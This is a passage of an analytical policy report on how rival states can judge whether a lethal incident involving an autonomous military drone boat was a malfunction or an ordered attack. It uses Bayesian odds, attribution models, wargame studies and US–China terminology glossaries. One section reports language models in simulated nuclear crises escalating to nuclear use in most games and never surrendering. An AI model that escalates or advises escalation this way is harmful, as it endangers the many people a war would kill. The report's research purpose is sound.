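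Her categories describe what a full investigation might establish, so they would be more useful to people who write reporting forms or plan an inquiry than to the frigate's captain. Colin Kahl, an American member of the dialogue, proposes that the United States and China draw up a joint taxonomy of failures and incidents, and agree on the meaning of each of her four government uses.

Such a negotiation would probably have to split her "accidental/unauthorized" pair, which groups a crew that launches a missile by mistake, as in the BrahMos case, with a commander who fires on purpose without permission. A mistaken launch calls for better procedures, but a deliberate, unauthorized one would worry a rival much more because it raises the question of whether the government controls its own forces. Her list also lacks an obvious place for the boat that cuts across the frigate's bows, since its AI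 model may contain no error if the engineers gave it the wrong goal.

Sun Chenghao, a Chinese participant, wants militaries to distinguish comprehensible from incomprehensible errors in their records. Comprehensible errors include flawed algorithms, imperfect data and disconnected sensors, and a military would log each one by its nature and effects. Incomprehensible errors come from systems whose workings nobody can follow or whose own learning has gone out of control. Because these errors may have no identifiable cause, Sun proposes regular assessment reports that list each time a system's decision diverged significantly from the expected outcome, such as when a drone misidentified a target. Over time, the pattern of divergences might show whether the errors came from the model's limits or from something outside it.

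An error can move from one group to the other. The lamp failure would be incomprehensible on the night of the incident but comprehensible once an engineer thought to check the training images. Sun's method also requires somebody to state the expected outcome in advance, which nobody has done for unforeseen situations. Still, separating the two groups would help A avoid naming a cause too early. If A's only category were "technical malfunction", its officers would feel pressure to name a technical cause within days, as India did in 2022, and they might have to withdraw it later. With an accepted category for errors that nobody can yet explain, A could truthfully say that it does not know why the boat fired. B might find that answer unsatisfying, but it would be less likely to catch A changing its story.

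### When a malfunction is also somebody's decision

An incident can involve both a malfunction and a deliberate choice, though governments often talk as though it must be one or the other. Whether a boat malfunctioned depends on how its behaviour compares with what its operators intended, while "deliberate" describes a choice that a person made. That choice may concern something other than the shot.

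American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft during the invasion of Iraq in 2003, a British Tornado in March and a US Navy F/A-18 in April. All three airmen aboard died. The Patriot is a ground-based air-defence system whose software classifies approaching objects. The software had classified the Tornado as a radar-homing missile, and the crew fired, believing they were defending themselves. A British board of inquiry found that the criteria for identifying such missiles were too broad for the threat in Iraq. The Tornado's identification transponder had probably failed, and the battery lacked communications equipment that would have given its crew a fuller picture of the airspace.

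The crew fired on purpose, but at a target that did not exist. Under the 2023 directive, the case would count as both a failure, because of faulty interaction between humans and machine, and an unintended engagement. Judged by what the operators intended, the label was a malfunction but the launch was not, because the crew chose to fire. The launch was not an unauthorised action either, since the crew's rules allowed self-defence. If the aircraft had belonged to a rival state, Washington could truthfully have said both that its soldiers meant to fire and that they did not mean to shoot down an aircraft. Using one word for the whole event would have misled the rival.

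According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), the directive now requires training that teaches operators the limits of a system's autonomy in realistic conditions. Such training might have given the Patriot crew more reason to doubt the label, but it would not have enabled them to identify the object in the sky.

CNAS would not call it a malfunction when a system follows its program to an outcome nobody wanted. Such cases also expose a gap in the engineering definition. *Dependability Threats*, a 2014 university lecture from the Hasso Plattner Institute, describes a failure as a departure from the specification or from correct service, and notes that the specification can contain a fault. Suppose A programs its boat to fire on any small craft that approaches at more than thirty knots. B's frigate then sends a fast launch past the boat to rescue a man overboard, and the boat fires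 on the launch. The boat met its specification but, because the firing rule was faulty, did not provide the service A wanted. It therefore failed by the standard of correct service but not by the standard of its specification.

Like the test of what the operators intended, and for the same reason, the test of correct service suits a framework between rivals better. But it gives A an easy excuse, since only A can say what service it wanted. The excuse is more convincing if the situation was hard to foresee. Fast rescue launches are common at sea, so A's engineers should have thought of them. An engineer who did think of them and kept the rule anyway would have chosen to put other people's lives at risk.

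That choice is even clearer when a military fields a weapon with a known defect. Suppose A's engineers discover the lamp problem, calculate that it will cause 0.6 wrong bursts a year, and tell the defence ministry, which deploys the boats anyway because it needs them. The ministry has accepted that wrong bursts will happen, although nobody orders any particular one. The scheme used by Avižienis and colleagues covers this case because it separates whether a fault was deliberate from whether it was malicious. A deliberate fault without malice is a bad decision, often a trade-off that people recognise as a fault only after something has gone wrong.

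Real procurement rules involve such trade-offs. Under the directive, minimising failures means reducing unintended engagements to an acceptable level while meeting the mission's objectives. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the senior review of a new autonomous weapon for urgent military need. In a memorandum signed on 28 September 2026, Hegseth told officials to grant interim approval to counter-drone systems when tests indicate low or manageable risk, and to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of use, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. These policies can be sensible, since soldiers also die when they lack a defence against drones. But they mean that a government may have knowingly accepted some chance of an accident before it happens.

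The known defect makes little difference to B's immediate decision. If A's ministry tolerated a faulty boat, A is more to blame for the dead sailors than if it knew nothing, and its legal responsibility may be greater too. But the ministry still did not order the burst as the start of an attack, so the probability *p* that B uses to decide whether to hit the missile ships has not risen. B has good grounds to demand compensation and the withdrawal of every boat with that software, but no more reason than before to strike pre-emptively, though B's public may not appreciate the difference.

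In a jamming incident, the victim may be the one who acted deliberately. Suppose the frigate was jamming all nearby radio links as routine protection against small drones, and this cut the boat off from the officer who would have cancelled the burst. The boat failed by the directive's definition. In Sisson's scheme, however, the crisis might begin with B's disruption of the boat, which B intended even though it did not foresee the result. A could say that B caused the shooting, and B could reply that any state sending an armed boat into a contested strait should expect jamming and design for it. Both arguments have some force. The directive supports B's, because it requires American weapons to function against adversaries who take realistic countermeasures.

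A third state may also want the boat to fail. Gallego (2026), a US senator writing to the Pentagon about the planned revision of the directive, warned that the United States could lose access to bases or airspace abroad after an incident, and that this gives adversaries a reason to trigger one by manipulating hastily fielded systems. The operator would then be telling the truth about a malfunction, even though a state that neither side was watching had caused it deliberately. B's fleet commander can rule out only one of these possibilities on his own, by checking what his ships were transmitting that night.

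## Why is intent hard to read from what a machine does?

B's fleet commander knows what the boat in the strait did, but he has to infer why it fired. His conclusion depends on how often an attack would look like this and how often a malfunction would. Nobody has good figures for either, but working through the inference with invented figures at least shows which ones matter.

### From behaviour to cause

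The rule applied earlier to the BrahMos missile is Bayes' rule in odds form. It multiplies the odds of an attack by the likelihood ratio, which is the chance of seeing the evidence if the incident was an attack divided by the chance of seeing it if the incident was a malfunction. A ratio above 1 raises the odds of an attack, a ratio below 1 lowers them, and a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged, however alarming the evidence looks.

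Suppose that in a calm month B expects one in ten incidents of this kind to be an attack, which gives prior odds of 1:9. One of A's drones then enters B's airspace alone. An attacker would usually send more than one, so B judges that a malfunction is three times as likely as an attack to produce a lone incursion. The odds of attack fall to 1:27, a probability of about 4 per cent. In a crisis B might start at odds of 1:1, and the same drone on the same route would lower them only to 1:3, a probability of 25 per cent.

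If all of A's drones in the area turn towards B's coast in the same minute, B might judge this ten times more likely in an attack than in a malfunction. The odds of an attack would then rise to 10:9 (53 per cent) in calm times and 10:1 (91 per cent) in a crisis.

Prior odds of 1:1 may be too pessimistic even for a crisis. When tension rises, A puts more vehicles to sea and both sides jam more, so malfunctions should also become more common. A government that raises its estimate of attacks but not of malfunctions will overestimate the odds that an incident is an attack.

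### Why a whole fleet can fail alike

If ten captains made the same wrong turn in the same minute, an order would be by far the best explanation. Ten boats running the same software could all make that turn because of a single fault. As the drones over Poland illustrated, a large number of intruders can be evidence of a shared cause as well as of an order, and the likelihood ratio of ten depends on how often such causes occur.

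Suppose the whole fleet would turn together in 40 per cent of attacks but only 4 per cent of malfunctions, which gives the ratio of ten. If A installs identical software on every boat and updates them all overnight, perhaps 20 per cent of malfunctions would affect the whole fleet, and the ratio would drop to two. If that share reached 40 per cent, the apparent coordination would not help B tell an attack from a malfunction.

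| What B sees | Likelihood ratio | Chance of attack, calm | Chance of attack, crisis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One drone strays alone | 1/3 | 4% | 25% |
| The whole fleet misbehaves identically | 10 | 53% | 91% |
| The same, if fleet-wide bugs are common | 2 | 18% | 67% |

A faulty update could cause this, and so could a change in the world that the software was not trained for. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) describes how a model loses accuracy as conditions drift from its training data, for example when a long conflict alters the environment or an army changes its uniforms. If B repainted its frigates, all of A's boats trained on the old colour would encounter the new one at about the same time. The 20 per cent figure could be far too high or too low, because this reasoning rests on how software spreads through a fleet, not on a record of military fleets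 failing together.

Shared software also makes it easy to count the same evidence several times. If one boat's turn were twice as likely in an attack as in a malfunction, and B's staff treated ten boats as ten independent observations, they would multiply the odds of an attack by 2¹⁰, or 1,024. But once one boat has turned, the other nine turns are mostly evidence that the boats run the same program.

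Better evidence would come from forces that do not share the boats' code. If A's crewed missile ships, forty kilometres away, turn towards the frigate at the same moment as the boats, a bug in the boats cannot explain their turn. If the missile ships hold their course, or hurry to get out of the boats' way, a malfunction becomes much more plausible. B could also check whether the same model of boat is misbehaving off A's own coast, where there is nothing to attack.

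### When the odds justify a response

B should respond when p, the probability it assigns to an attack after weighing the evidence, exceeds F / (F + M), the threshold from the first calculation about the strait. F is how much worse off B is if it responds to a malfunction than if it holds back, and M is how much worse off it is if it holds back after an attack than if it responds. The loss of the two sailors does not affect F or M, because B has suffered it whatever it does next.

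At the earlier threshold of one in ten, B would excuse the lone drone in the calm month but respond to it in the crisis. It would respond to the fleet in both periods, even after allowing for shared software. If wrongly holding back were only twice as bad as wrongly responding, the threshold would be one in three. In the calm month, allowing for shared software lowers B's estimate of the chance that the fleet incident was an attack from 53 to 18 per cent, so B would then hold back instead of responding.

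*A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) says that accidents have often raised tensions between countries but not led to escalation. The Gulf of Tonkin is a counterexample if misread radar returns count as an accident. Even if the claim is broadly right, it describes forces in which people made nearly all the decisions, so it may be a poor guide to the odds B should start from when the boat is autonomous.

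### Seeing a plan where there was none

B's officers base both the prior odds and the likelihood ratio on their beliefs about A, and those beliefs tend to err in particular directions. In *Hypotheses on Misperception*, the American political scientist Robert Jervis (1968) proposed several such errors, including that governments see the conduct of others as "more centralized, disciplined, and coordinated than it is". Jervis attributes this partly to outsiders seeing the finished act but little of the bargaining, confusion and disobedience behind it. They therefore construct a rational explanation, although they know such an explanation would not fit their own government's policies.

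A government with this bias underestimates how often its rival's forces misbehave without orders. If B believed that A's navy never lost control of anything by accident, it might think an attack was just as likely as a malfunction to produce a lone stray drone. The likelihood ratio would then be 1, and B's estimate would stay at 10 per cent in the calm month and 50 per cent in the crisis, instead of falling to 4 and 25 per cent.

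Jervis describes a related error in Samoa in the late 1880s, when American and German agents behaved provocatively while their capitals were trying to settle a dispute. Each capital tended to assume that its own agents were obeying instructions and that the other side's agents were carrying out official policy. Similarly, in the strait, A's headquarters, confident that its boat followed its program, might conclude that the frigate must have provoked it, while B might assume that the burst was A's policy.

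People also count evidence as support for their theory when it fits a rival theory equally well. Before Germany invaded Norway in 1940, the British and the Norwegians detected German ships heading towards Norway but expected them to try to break out into the Atlantic. The ships' initial course was consistent with either plan, but observers took it as confirmation of the one they expected.

Jervis also thinks that decision-makers generally see other states as more hostile than they are. He adds that correcting this may not serve their interests, because wrongly trusting an aggressor can do more harm than wrongly suspecting a friend. The threshold formula already allows for that danger through M, since a large M lowers the threshold for acting. A government that also exaggerates p to be safe counts the same danger twice.

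He calls the propositions hypotheses and supports them with historical episodes and some psychology experiments. They predate autonomous weapons, so wargames and experiments would have to test whether people extend the same suspicion to machines. There is some reason to expect that they do, since identical boats do have a common source for their behaviour. An observer might correctly infer that source but wrongly assume it was an order.

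### What autonomy removes and what it adds

When a crewed boat comes too close to a frigate, the captain can test the crew's intentions by hailing them on the radio, shining a light at them or firing a warning shot, and then watching what they do. Frightened or confused people usually slow down, turn or wave their arms, and even a crew with orders to attack may visibly hesitate. An uncrewed boat may fail to answer a hail whether it is attacking or malfunctioning, and if silence is equally likely in both cases, it doesn't help the captain tell which is happening.

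Removing the crew also changes what a government risks by sending the boat. Yarhi-Milo describes one school of thought in which observers judge a rival's intentions from actions that involve sacrifice or risk, because a state with benign aims and a state with malign ones could equally take an action that involves neither. A government that sends forty sailors close to an enemy frigate risks their lives, which suggests that the mission matters to it. If it sends an empty boat, it risks only money. *Autonomous Weapons And Coercive Threats* argues that autonomous weapons prevent some important forms of signalling. A strong state can use them to make credible threats without a tripwire, a small force placed where an attacker would have to fight it and so draw its government into the war. But a tripwire gives rivals evidence of a state's intentions because it puts soldiers' lives at risk.

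Autonomy also makes incidents unfold faster. Egel (2021), in *Reducing Military Risks through OSCE Instruments*, notes that the faster a weapon operates, the less chance people have to correct its mistakes. If the boat turns, closes in and fires within twenty seconds, A's officer has no time to cancel the burst, and B's captain has no time to collect evidence that would show whether the boat malfunctioned or was ordered to fire. Egel considers malfunctions less dangerous than how other states might interpret and respond to these weapons.

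It is also hard to tell why the boat acted as it did, sometimes even for A. A system that improves itself by unsupervised learning finds patterns in unlabelled data, so its user does not choose how it improves and may not know how it classifies what it detects. Egel warns that such a system could learn responses that look escalatory to others.

An autonomous boat can also carry out an order that its government no longer wants carried out. Leys, in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, International Crises, and Anticipatory Self-Defense*, uses the name "Battle of New Orleans" for the problem of disaggregated command and control. British and American troops fought that battle in January 1815, two weeks after their negotiators had signed a peace treaty. If A had ordered its boats to fire on approaching ships and then changed its mind, a boat without a communications link would still follow the old order.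 B could correctly conclude that somebody had ordered the burst of fire and still misjudge what A wanted that night.

### The case for predictable machines

Machines may nevertheless be easier to read than people. Horowitz, writing mainly about nuclear forces, points out that tired, angry or undertrained people make deadly mistakes, and that militaries have strong reasons to want weapons that work and remain under their control. An autonomous system does not act out of panic or resentment, and it would not have misheard a ground controller as the Russian pilot apparently did over the Black Sea. Egel considers pre-programmed systems more predictable than those that learn, and less likely to cause escalation through misunderstanding, but she doubts that even algorithms that do well in training will cope with the confusion of war.

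B, though, can predict the boat only if it knows the boat's rules. A's engineers could look up what the boat does when it loses its link, but B's captain may be seeing that behavior for the first time. Predictability therefore helps B judge intent only to the extent that A shares the rules or B has watched enough of A's boats to infer them.

Greater reliability can also make the remaining accidents more dangerous. Suppose A's engineers make malfunctions ten times rarer, while attacks remain as common as before. In a calm month, the prior odds that an incident is an attack rise from 1:9 to 10:9, and B's estimate of the chance that a lone stray is an attack rises from 4 to 27 per cent. If B responds whenever that chance exceeds one in ten, it would have excused every accidental stray by the old boats but would respond to every one by the new boats, and each could start a war. A would still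 have good reason to improve its boats, but would also have to help B recognise the remaining accidents.

### A model in which the odds depend on strategy

This section has so far treated the odds of attack as fixed, but A's leaders choose whether to attack. If they know that B will excuse a single stray machine, they can attack with one machine at little risk of retaliation. Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020) built a mathematical model of such choices in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*. They designed it for cyber-attacks, where the victim often cannot tell who was responsible, or even whether there was an attack.

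In the model, one defender faces one or more potential attackers, at most one of which gets an opportunity to attack. An attacker takes the opportunity if its gain outweighs the added risk of retaliation. The defender then receives an imperfect signal and decides whom to hit, if anyone. Hitting the actual attacker brings the defender a benefit *y*, which is less than 1, and hitting an innocent suspect brings it *y* − 1, a net loss. So the defender retaliates when it puts the probability of a suspect's guilt above 1 − *y*. This is the threshold F / (F + M), with F = 1 − *y* and M = *y*.

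The defender can make three kinds of mistake. A false alarm is a perceived attack that never happened, as in 2018, when the Democratic National Committee reported an apparent Russian intrusion that turned out to be a test commissioned by the party's Michigan branch. Misidentification means blaming the wrong attacker. In 1998 American investigators at first blamed Iraq for intrusions into military computers that three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel had carried out. A detection failure is a real attack that the victim does not recognise. Iranian engineers spent more than a year blaming faulty parts, incompetence or domestic sabotage for centrifuge breakdowns that the Stuxnet computer worm had caused.

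Baliga and colleagues prove that their model has only one equilibrium, a combination of strategies in which no one can gain by changing only their own strategy. In that equilibrium, if one attacker becomes more aggressive, all of them attack more often, because the others can hope that the defender will blame the more aggressive one.

They also prove that better information does not always improve deterrence. Reducing false alarms always helps, as does detecting more attacks that the defender can attribute correctly. But evidence that removes the last doubts about who is guilty can encourage attacks. In their example, with a single attacker, an alarm sounds in three-quarters of attacks and a quarter of the time when there is no attack. The attacker strikes at one opportunity in four, and the defender retaliates after two alarms in three. The defender then learns to recognise a piece of code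 that proves guilt, but finds it in only a quarter of attacks. An alarm without the code now looks more like a false one, so the defender retaliates after only one such alarm in three, and the attacker strikes at one opportunity in three.

In the strait, the code could be an intercepted order. If A knows that B sometimes intercepts its orders, a burst with no intercepted order looks more innocent than before, so A gains more from a deliberate attack that leaves no trace. This depends on A knowing roughly what B can detect, which is plausible between navies that watch each other constantly.

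A defender does better if it can commit in advance, but the best commitment does not increase retaliation after every signal. In another example, one warning sign is equally common with and without an attack, and a second is three times as common in an attack. A defender deciding on the spot retaliates half the time after either sign. If it commits in advance, it never retaliates after the first sign and retaliates three-quarters of the time after the second, and attacks become rarer. B might therefore announce that it will not shoot at A's ships over a lone stray, but very probably will if the missile ships join in.

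Both examples also apply well to the question of whether an incident was intended, because a defender with only one possible attacker is already asking whether there was an attack at all. Here, a false alarm is a malfunction that B takes for an attack. A's more reliable boats make each incident more suspicious, as calculated above, but the theorem about false alarms implies that this suspicion also deters A's leaders from ordering attacks and passing them off as faults.

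The result about attackers hiding behind one another applies here only if a third state could have caused the incident. *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014) raises intent and attribution together when it asks whether a drone that crosses a border does so by mistake or as an act of aggression, "and by whom?" If B knows that state C has been spoofing boats in the strait, B will suspect A less after a burst, so A can attack with less fear of retaliation. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) suggests that AI could make sophisticated cyber-attacks very difficult to trace, which would give A more cover of this kind.

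The model also leaves out other parts of the problem. It assumes a fixed rate of false alarms, so hitting an innocent party over an accident does no good. In practice, A decides how thoroughly to test its boats, and fear of retaliation might make it more careful. The model also treats each attacker as a single decision-maker, which excludes a local commander who fires without approval. And it ends once the defender has chosen whom to hit, although in the strait much of the harm from a mistaken response would come from what A did next.

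In the model, the attackers also cannot communicate with the defender before it decides whether to retaliate. Baliga and colleagues suggest adding messages as an extension, and note that each attacker would send only those that made retaliation against itself least likely. A's leaders would have the same motive to report a malfunction, whether or not one had occurred.

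## How do decision-makers react to machine accidents in wargames and experiments?

The calculations so far describe what a consistent decision-maker in B's position would do. To learn what real officers and officials might do, researchers run wargames, in which players take roles in a scripted crisis and decide how to respond, or surveys that present a written scenario. Researchers can run the same crisis twice and change one fact, which is impossible with real incidents. But neither method can predict a real crisis, partly because participants know that nobody will die.

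### Losing a drone and losing a crew

In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia publicly ignored the incident. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Wargame of Drones*, tested whether having a crew aboard could explain such a difference. He randomly assigned 28 people with military experience to seven teams. Each team had thirty minutes to plan the US response after a fictional state, Katunia, shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft over an ally's territory. Four teams learned that the aircraft was an unarmed Predator drone, and the other three learned that it was a crewed plane and that all four people aboard had died.

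All three teams that lost a crew recommended military strikes, and none of the four that lost a drone did. The drone teams preferred steps such as diplomatic protests, fighter escorts for later flights and a show of force. "We are not going to war over a Predator," one army officer said. But the drone teams also worried that doing nothing would invite further attacks, and they worried about this more than Lin-Greenberg had expected.

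Seven teams are too few for much statistical analysis, but all three teams in the crewed group recommended strikes and none of the other four did. If the type of aircraft made no difference and three of the teams were going to recommend strikes anyway, random assignment had only a 1 in 35 chance of putting exactly those three in the crewed group.

In the game, the crew died whenever a crewed aircraft was lost, so the results could not show whether players reacted to the deaths or only to the presence of a crew. Lin-Greenberg therefore surveyed 158 US officers, telling some that the pilot had died, others that he had been captured, and others that he had been rescued. Even when the pilot survived, officers chose more forceful responses on average than after the loss of a drone.

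If A's officers think the same way, they would probably treat the sinking of their patrol boat as a loss of equipment, so sinking it would be much less risky for B than sinking a crewed missile ship. But B has lost two sailors, so its officers' situation is closer to that of the teams that recommended strikes. Those teams had no doubt that Katunia had attacked the aircraft, so the study cannot show whether uncertainty about the cause would have restrained them.

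Milder reactions to each incident may also make incidents more common. Lin-Greenberg cites another of his wargames as evidence that leaders may be more willing to shoot down a drone if they expect little retaliation. According to MIT's *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*, his later book adds that leaders are also more willing to send drones into disputes.

### When a state's own weapon misfires

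*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) examines an accident from the perspective of the side that caused it. In 48 teams, 214 national-security experts played senior US officials in a fictional crisis near Taiwan. Chinese militia boats are harassing an American carrier group, and its commander asks for permission to use an AI system that links the ships' defences and can fire without a human decision. The teams first recommended rules for using the system. The researchers told some teams that it had assessed threats correctly in 70 to 85 per cent of tests, and others that it had done so in 95 to 99 per cent. They also varied how well the crew was trained.

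Whatever a team recommended, the president authorised the system, and a destroyer opened fire on the militia boats and killed Chinese fishermen. The researchers told every team that the system had not performed as intended. In one version, China called for calm and its boats withdrew. In the other, China claimed the seas around Taiwan as internal waters and moved to take control of the island's airspace. The teams then had to plan a response.

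China's behaviour had a statistically significant effect on what the teams chose, but the system's accuracy and the crew's training did not. The lack of an effect from accuracy and training is weak evidence that they don't matter. When two groups of *n* teams choose an action about half the time, a study has roughly an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of

*d* ≈ 2.8 × √(0.5 / *n*).

With 24 teams in each group, *d* is about 0.4. If better test results had made teams 20 percentage points more willing to let the system fire by itself, the study would probably have missed it.

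The teams' attitudes before the accident seem to have persisted after it. Teams that had acted aggressively in the first round had a 94 per cent chance of acting aggressively in the second, compared with 65 per cent for teams that had chosen de-escalatory actions. These percentages are less alarming than they look, because the researchers counted gathering intelligence and increasing weapons production as aggressive. In the second round, only diplomacy and economic incentives counted as de-escalatory.

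Every team knew that the shooting was a malfunction, so the game cannot show whether that knowledge affected their choices. The script also fixed how China interpreted the shooting. Even in the calmer version, China's foreign ministry blamed the deaths on "US aggression". The players therefore faced a rival that had misread the accident or was pretending to, and they had no chance to find out what might have persuaded it.

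Stanford's Hoover Institution has run a similar game from the Chinese side. *How AI could make wars go nuclear*, by the Vox correspondent Joshua Keating (2026), describes a session he played in autumn 2025 with political staffers and China specialists in Washington. They played vice-chairs of China's Central Military Commission and had to decide whether to use an AI defence system that had reached 95 per cent accuracy in tests. Every group insisted that a human approve each shot, even as the crisis worsened. In the game's script, the system malfunctioned anyway and killed Americans. American politicians demanded payback, and US ships began joint patrols with Taiwan's navy.

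That precaution could have made the accident harder to explain. If China had told Washington beforehand that a human approved every shot, Washington would have had good reason to think someone had approved this one. Keating gives one participant's account of the game, and the players were people in Washington imagining how Chinese commanders would think, so the game is better evidence of what worries American specialists than of what Beijing would do.

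### Autonomy as a signal

Players may also use a weapon's autonomy as a signal. In the wargame behind RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), players put their systems on different autonomous settings to show resolve. RAND also reports that the speed of the autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. It calls the study exploratory, and a single game cannot show whether the same players would have avoided that escalation with slower, crewed forces.

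In the strait, this kind of signalling would make a malfunction harder to recognise. Suppose A gives its boats more freedom to fire to make B back off, and one of them then fires by mistake. The burst would look like the danger A wanted B to fear.

*Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) reports a survey experiment which suggests that automating a nuclear threat can make it more effective. The experiment gave British members of parliament and the general public a scenario in which Russia has invaded Estonia and threatens a nuclear attack on NATO countries that come to Estonia's aid. Respondents found the threat more credible, and were more willing to back down, when Russia had automated it. One reason to expect this is that a leader might hesitate to start a nuclear war that would destroy his own country, while an automated system would not.

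The experiment concerned nuclear threats, so it is only indirect evidence about accidents at sea. If people readily believe that a machine will act where a leader would hesitate, they may also more readily believe that one fired without an order. But a government that has gained influence by announcing that its weapons will fire automatically would struggle to convince its rival that a shot was a mistake, because the rival would probably assume that it had carried out the threat.

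### Language models as players

Researchers have also had language models play these games, which matters if governments ask such models for advice during an incident. The early results are now mostly of historical interest. Lamparth and colleagues had three OpenAI models simulate whole teams in the Taiwan crisis. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the human teams did, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. Describing everyone on a team as a strict pacifist or an "aggressive sociopath" did not significantly change the models' choices.

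In another Taiwan game, the National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024), an AI-led American team was more cautious than a human-led one. China invaded Taiwan when it faced the AI team and backed down when it faced the humans. One game of each kind is weak evidence, but the outcome shows how restraint could also be the wrong choice.

In February 2026 Kenneth Payne of King's College London published a preprint about simulated nuclear crises between GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Press accounts disagree about how often the models used nuclear weapons. Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* reports that they used tactical nuclear weapons in about 75 per cent of games. Jacobs, in *Simulated war scenarios reveal AI's tendency to push toward nuclear strikes*, puts the figure at 95 per cent. The text of Computer Weekly's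 *AI chooses nuclear escalation in 95% of simulated crises* applies that figure to "nuclear signalling", which includes threats. The accounts agree that no model surrendered.

It is unclear how much of this comes from the models and how much from the games. Keating notes that other researchers have obtained less escalatory advice by changing the models' instructions. League and Dawson (2026) ran their own game, in which AI players faced a border dispute between two nuclear-armed states. They answer the question in their title, *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, with "We Don't Know". None of this is good evidence of how a human fleet commander would judge a burst of gunfire from a patrol boat.

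### Would anyone believe a claim of malfunction?

B's fleet commander would have to decide whether to believe A's claim of a malfunction. The people in these studies were in different positions:

| Study | Position of the players or respondents | What they knew about the cause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lin-Greenberg | Officers of a state that lost an aircraft | A rival had shot it down |
| Lamparth and colleagues | Officials of the state whose weapon misfired | The weapon had not performed as intended |
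| Hoover game, as told by Keating | Commanders of the state whose weapon misfired | The weapon had malfunctioned |
| Schwartz and Horowitz | Politicians and citizens of a state under nuclear threat | No accident had taken place |

An exercise at a CNAS workshop came closer to testing whether a shared framework would help. Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* describes the exercise's 2030 scenario, in which Chinese live-fire exercises in the Spratly Islands bring large numbers of American and Chinese autonomous systems close together. Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs Hoover's wargames, divided the participants into groups and asked each to imagine how the crisis would unfold with different confidence-building measures already in place. Founders Pledge, which helped fund the project, says the exercise seemed to reveal weaknesses in CNAS's draft proposals, but does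 not report whether any group's measures prevented escalation.

To test this directly, researchers could put players on B's side and present every team with the same incident, a burst of fire that kills two people. One group would hear A blame a software error, another would hear A blame an officer who fired without approval, and a third would hear no explanation. The researchers could then add evidence, such as a log from the boat or a sudden turn by A's missile ships, and measure how much each item changed the players' minds.

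Researchers would need to ask players separately how likely they think it is that A's leaders ordered the burst and what they would do about it. A team might believe A's explanation and still retaliate because sailors died and the public expects it, or disbelieve A and hold back because it fears a war. If researchers recorded only the response, they could not tell whether the explanation had failed to convince the players or had convinced them without changing their decision. The answers would also show how much suspicion each team needed before it was willing to strike, and so whether real officers have anything like the response threshold in the earlier calculations.

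Such an experiment would be expensive to run as a wargame. Detecting a difference of 20 percentage points between two groups would take about 98 teams in each, according to the formula above. Three groups would need 294 teams, or about 1,300 people if the teams were as large as those in the Taiwan game, which is six times as many experts as Lamparth and colleagues recruited. A survey that treated each respondent separately would need only about 300 people, but it would miss the arguments within a team, which matter because governments rarely leave such decisions to one person. Lin-Greenberg's combination of a few games with a larger survey is probably the most practical model.

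The players' nationality would matter too. Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge that their sample leans towards the American perspective, and Lin-Greenberg recommends repeating his games with players from other countries. If the framework is meant for Washington and Beijing, Chinese officers would need to judge the same incident as American officers, with A's message in Chinese, since they might understand "malfunction" or "unauthorised" differently.

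## Do rival governments mean the same things by the key terms?

Officials in Washington and Beijing might understand several words differently in the hours after an incident, including "malfunction." The best evidence of such differences comes from the unofficial Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, which began in 2019. The American team is convened by the Brookings Institution, and the Chinese team by the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing (Tsinghua CISS below, to distinguish it from the Islamabad think tank CISS). Each team has written a glossary, and some of the definitions differ so much that an American and a Chinese officer using them would reach opposite conclusions about the same burst of gunfire.

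### Two glossaries instead of one

Brookings (2024) published the American glossary on 30 August 2024, then added nine terms in March 2025 and one more in January 2026. Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024) contains the Chinese team's first definitions. At a meeting in Munich in February 2025, the two sides proposed 20 terms for AI risks and exchanged definitions of nine, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025).

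The teams wrote two glossaries because they wanted each side to know precisely what the other meant by its terms. A single glossary would have done this less well, because its definitions would have been compromises and Chinese officers would have kept using Chinese military terms anyway. Some terms also have no exact counterpart. For "chain of command", the Chinese team gives "command relationship" as the closest expression and adds that such relationships can change when forces regroup. Writing two glossaries also meant the teams didn't have to negotiate shared definitions, which neither had the authority to do. The European states that could not agree on cybersecurity terms in 2013 also began by exchanging national lists.

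Neither glossary is official. The American team drew on government publications where it could but expects official policy to supersede its definitions, and the Chinese team calls its findings interim. However, the Chinese working group included two retired senior colonels and two professors from the National University of Defense Technology, which belongs to the Chinese armed forces. The group's entries are therefore probably a fair guide to how Chinese military specialists would read a message from Washington, but a less reliable guide to what the defence ministry would say in a crisis.

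### Autonomous weapons

The American team uses the definition in Directive 3000.09, which depends only on the operator's role and so covers good and bad weapons alike. The Chinese team quotes a working paper that China submitted to UN talks in 2022, which divides autonomous weapons into "unacceptable" ones, which states should prohibit, and "acceptable" ones, which they should regulate. An unacceptable weapon has at least five features:

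- **Lethality:** it carries a payload sufficient to kill.
- **Full autonomy:** no human intervenes or exercises control at any point in the mission.
- **Irreversibility:** nobody can stop it after activation.
- **Indiscriminate killing:** it carries out its lethal task regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
- **Evolution:** it learns from its environment and expands its functions beyond what humans predicted.

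The wording implies that a weapon must have all five to be unacceptable. Few armed forces would want such a weapon, since it would endanger their own side, so China and other states would give up very little by banning this category. The Israeli Harpy would fall outside the ban because it attacks only the sources of certain electronic emissions.

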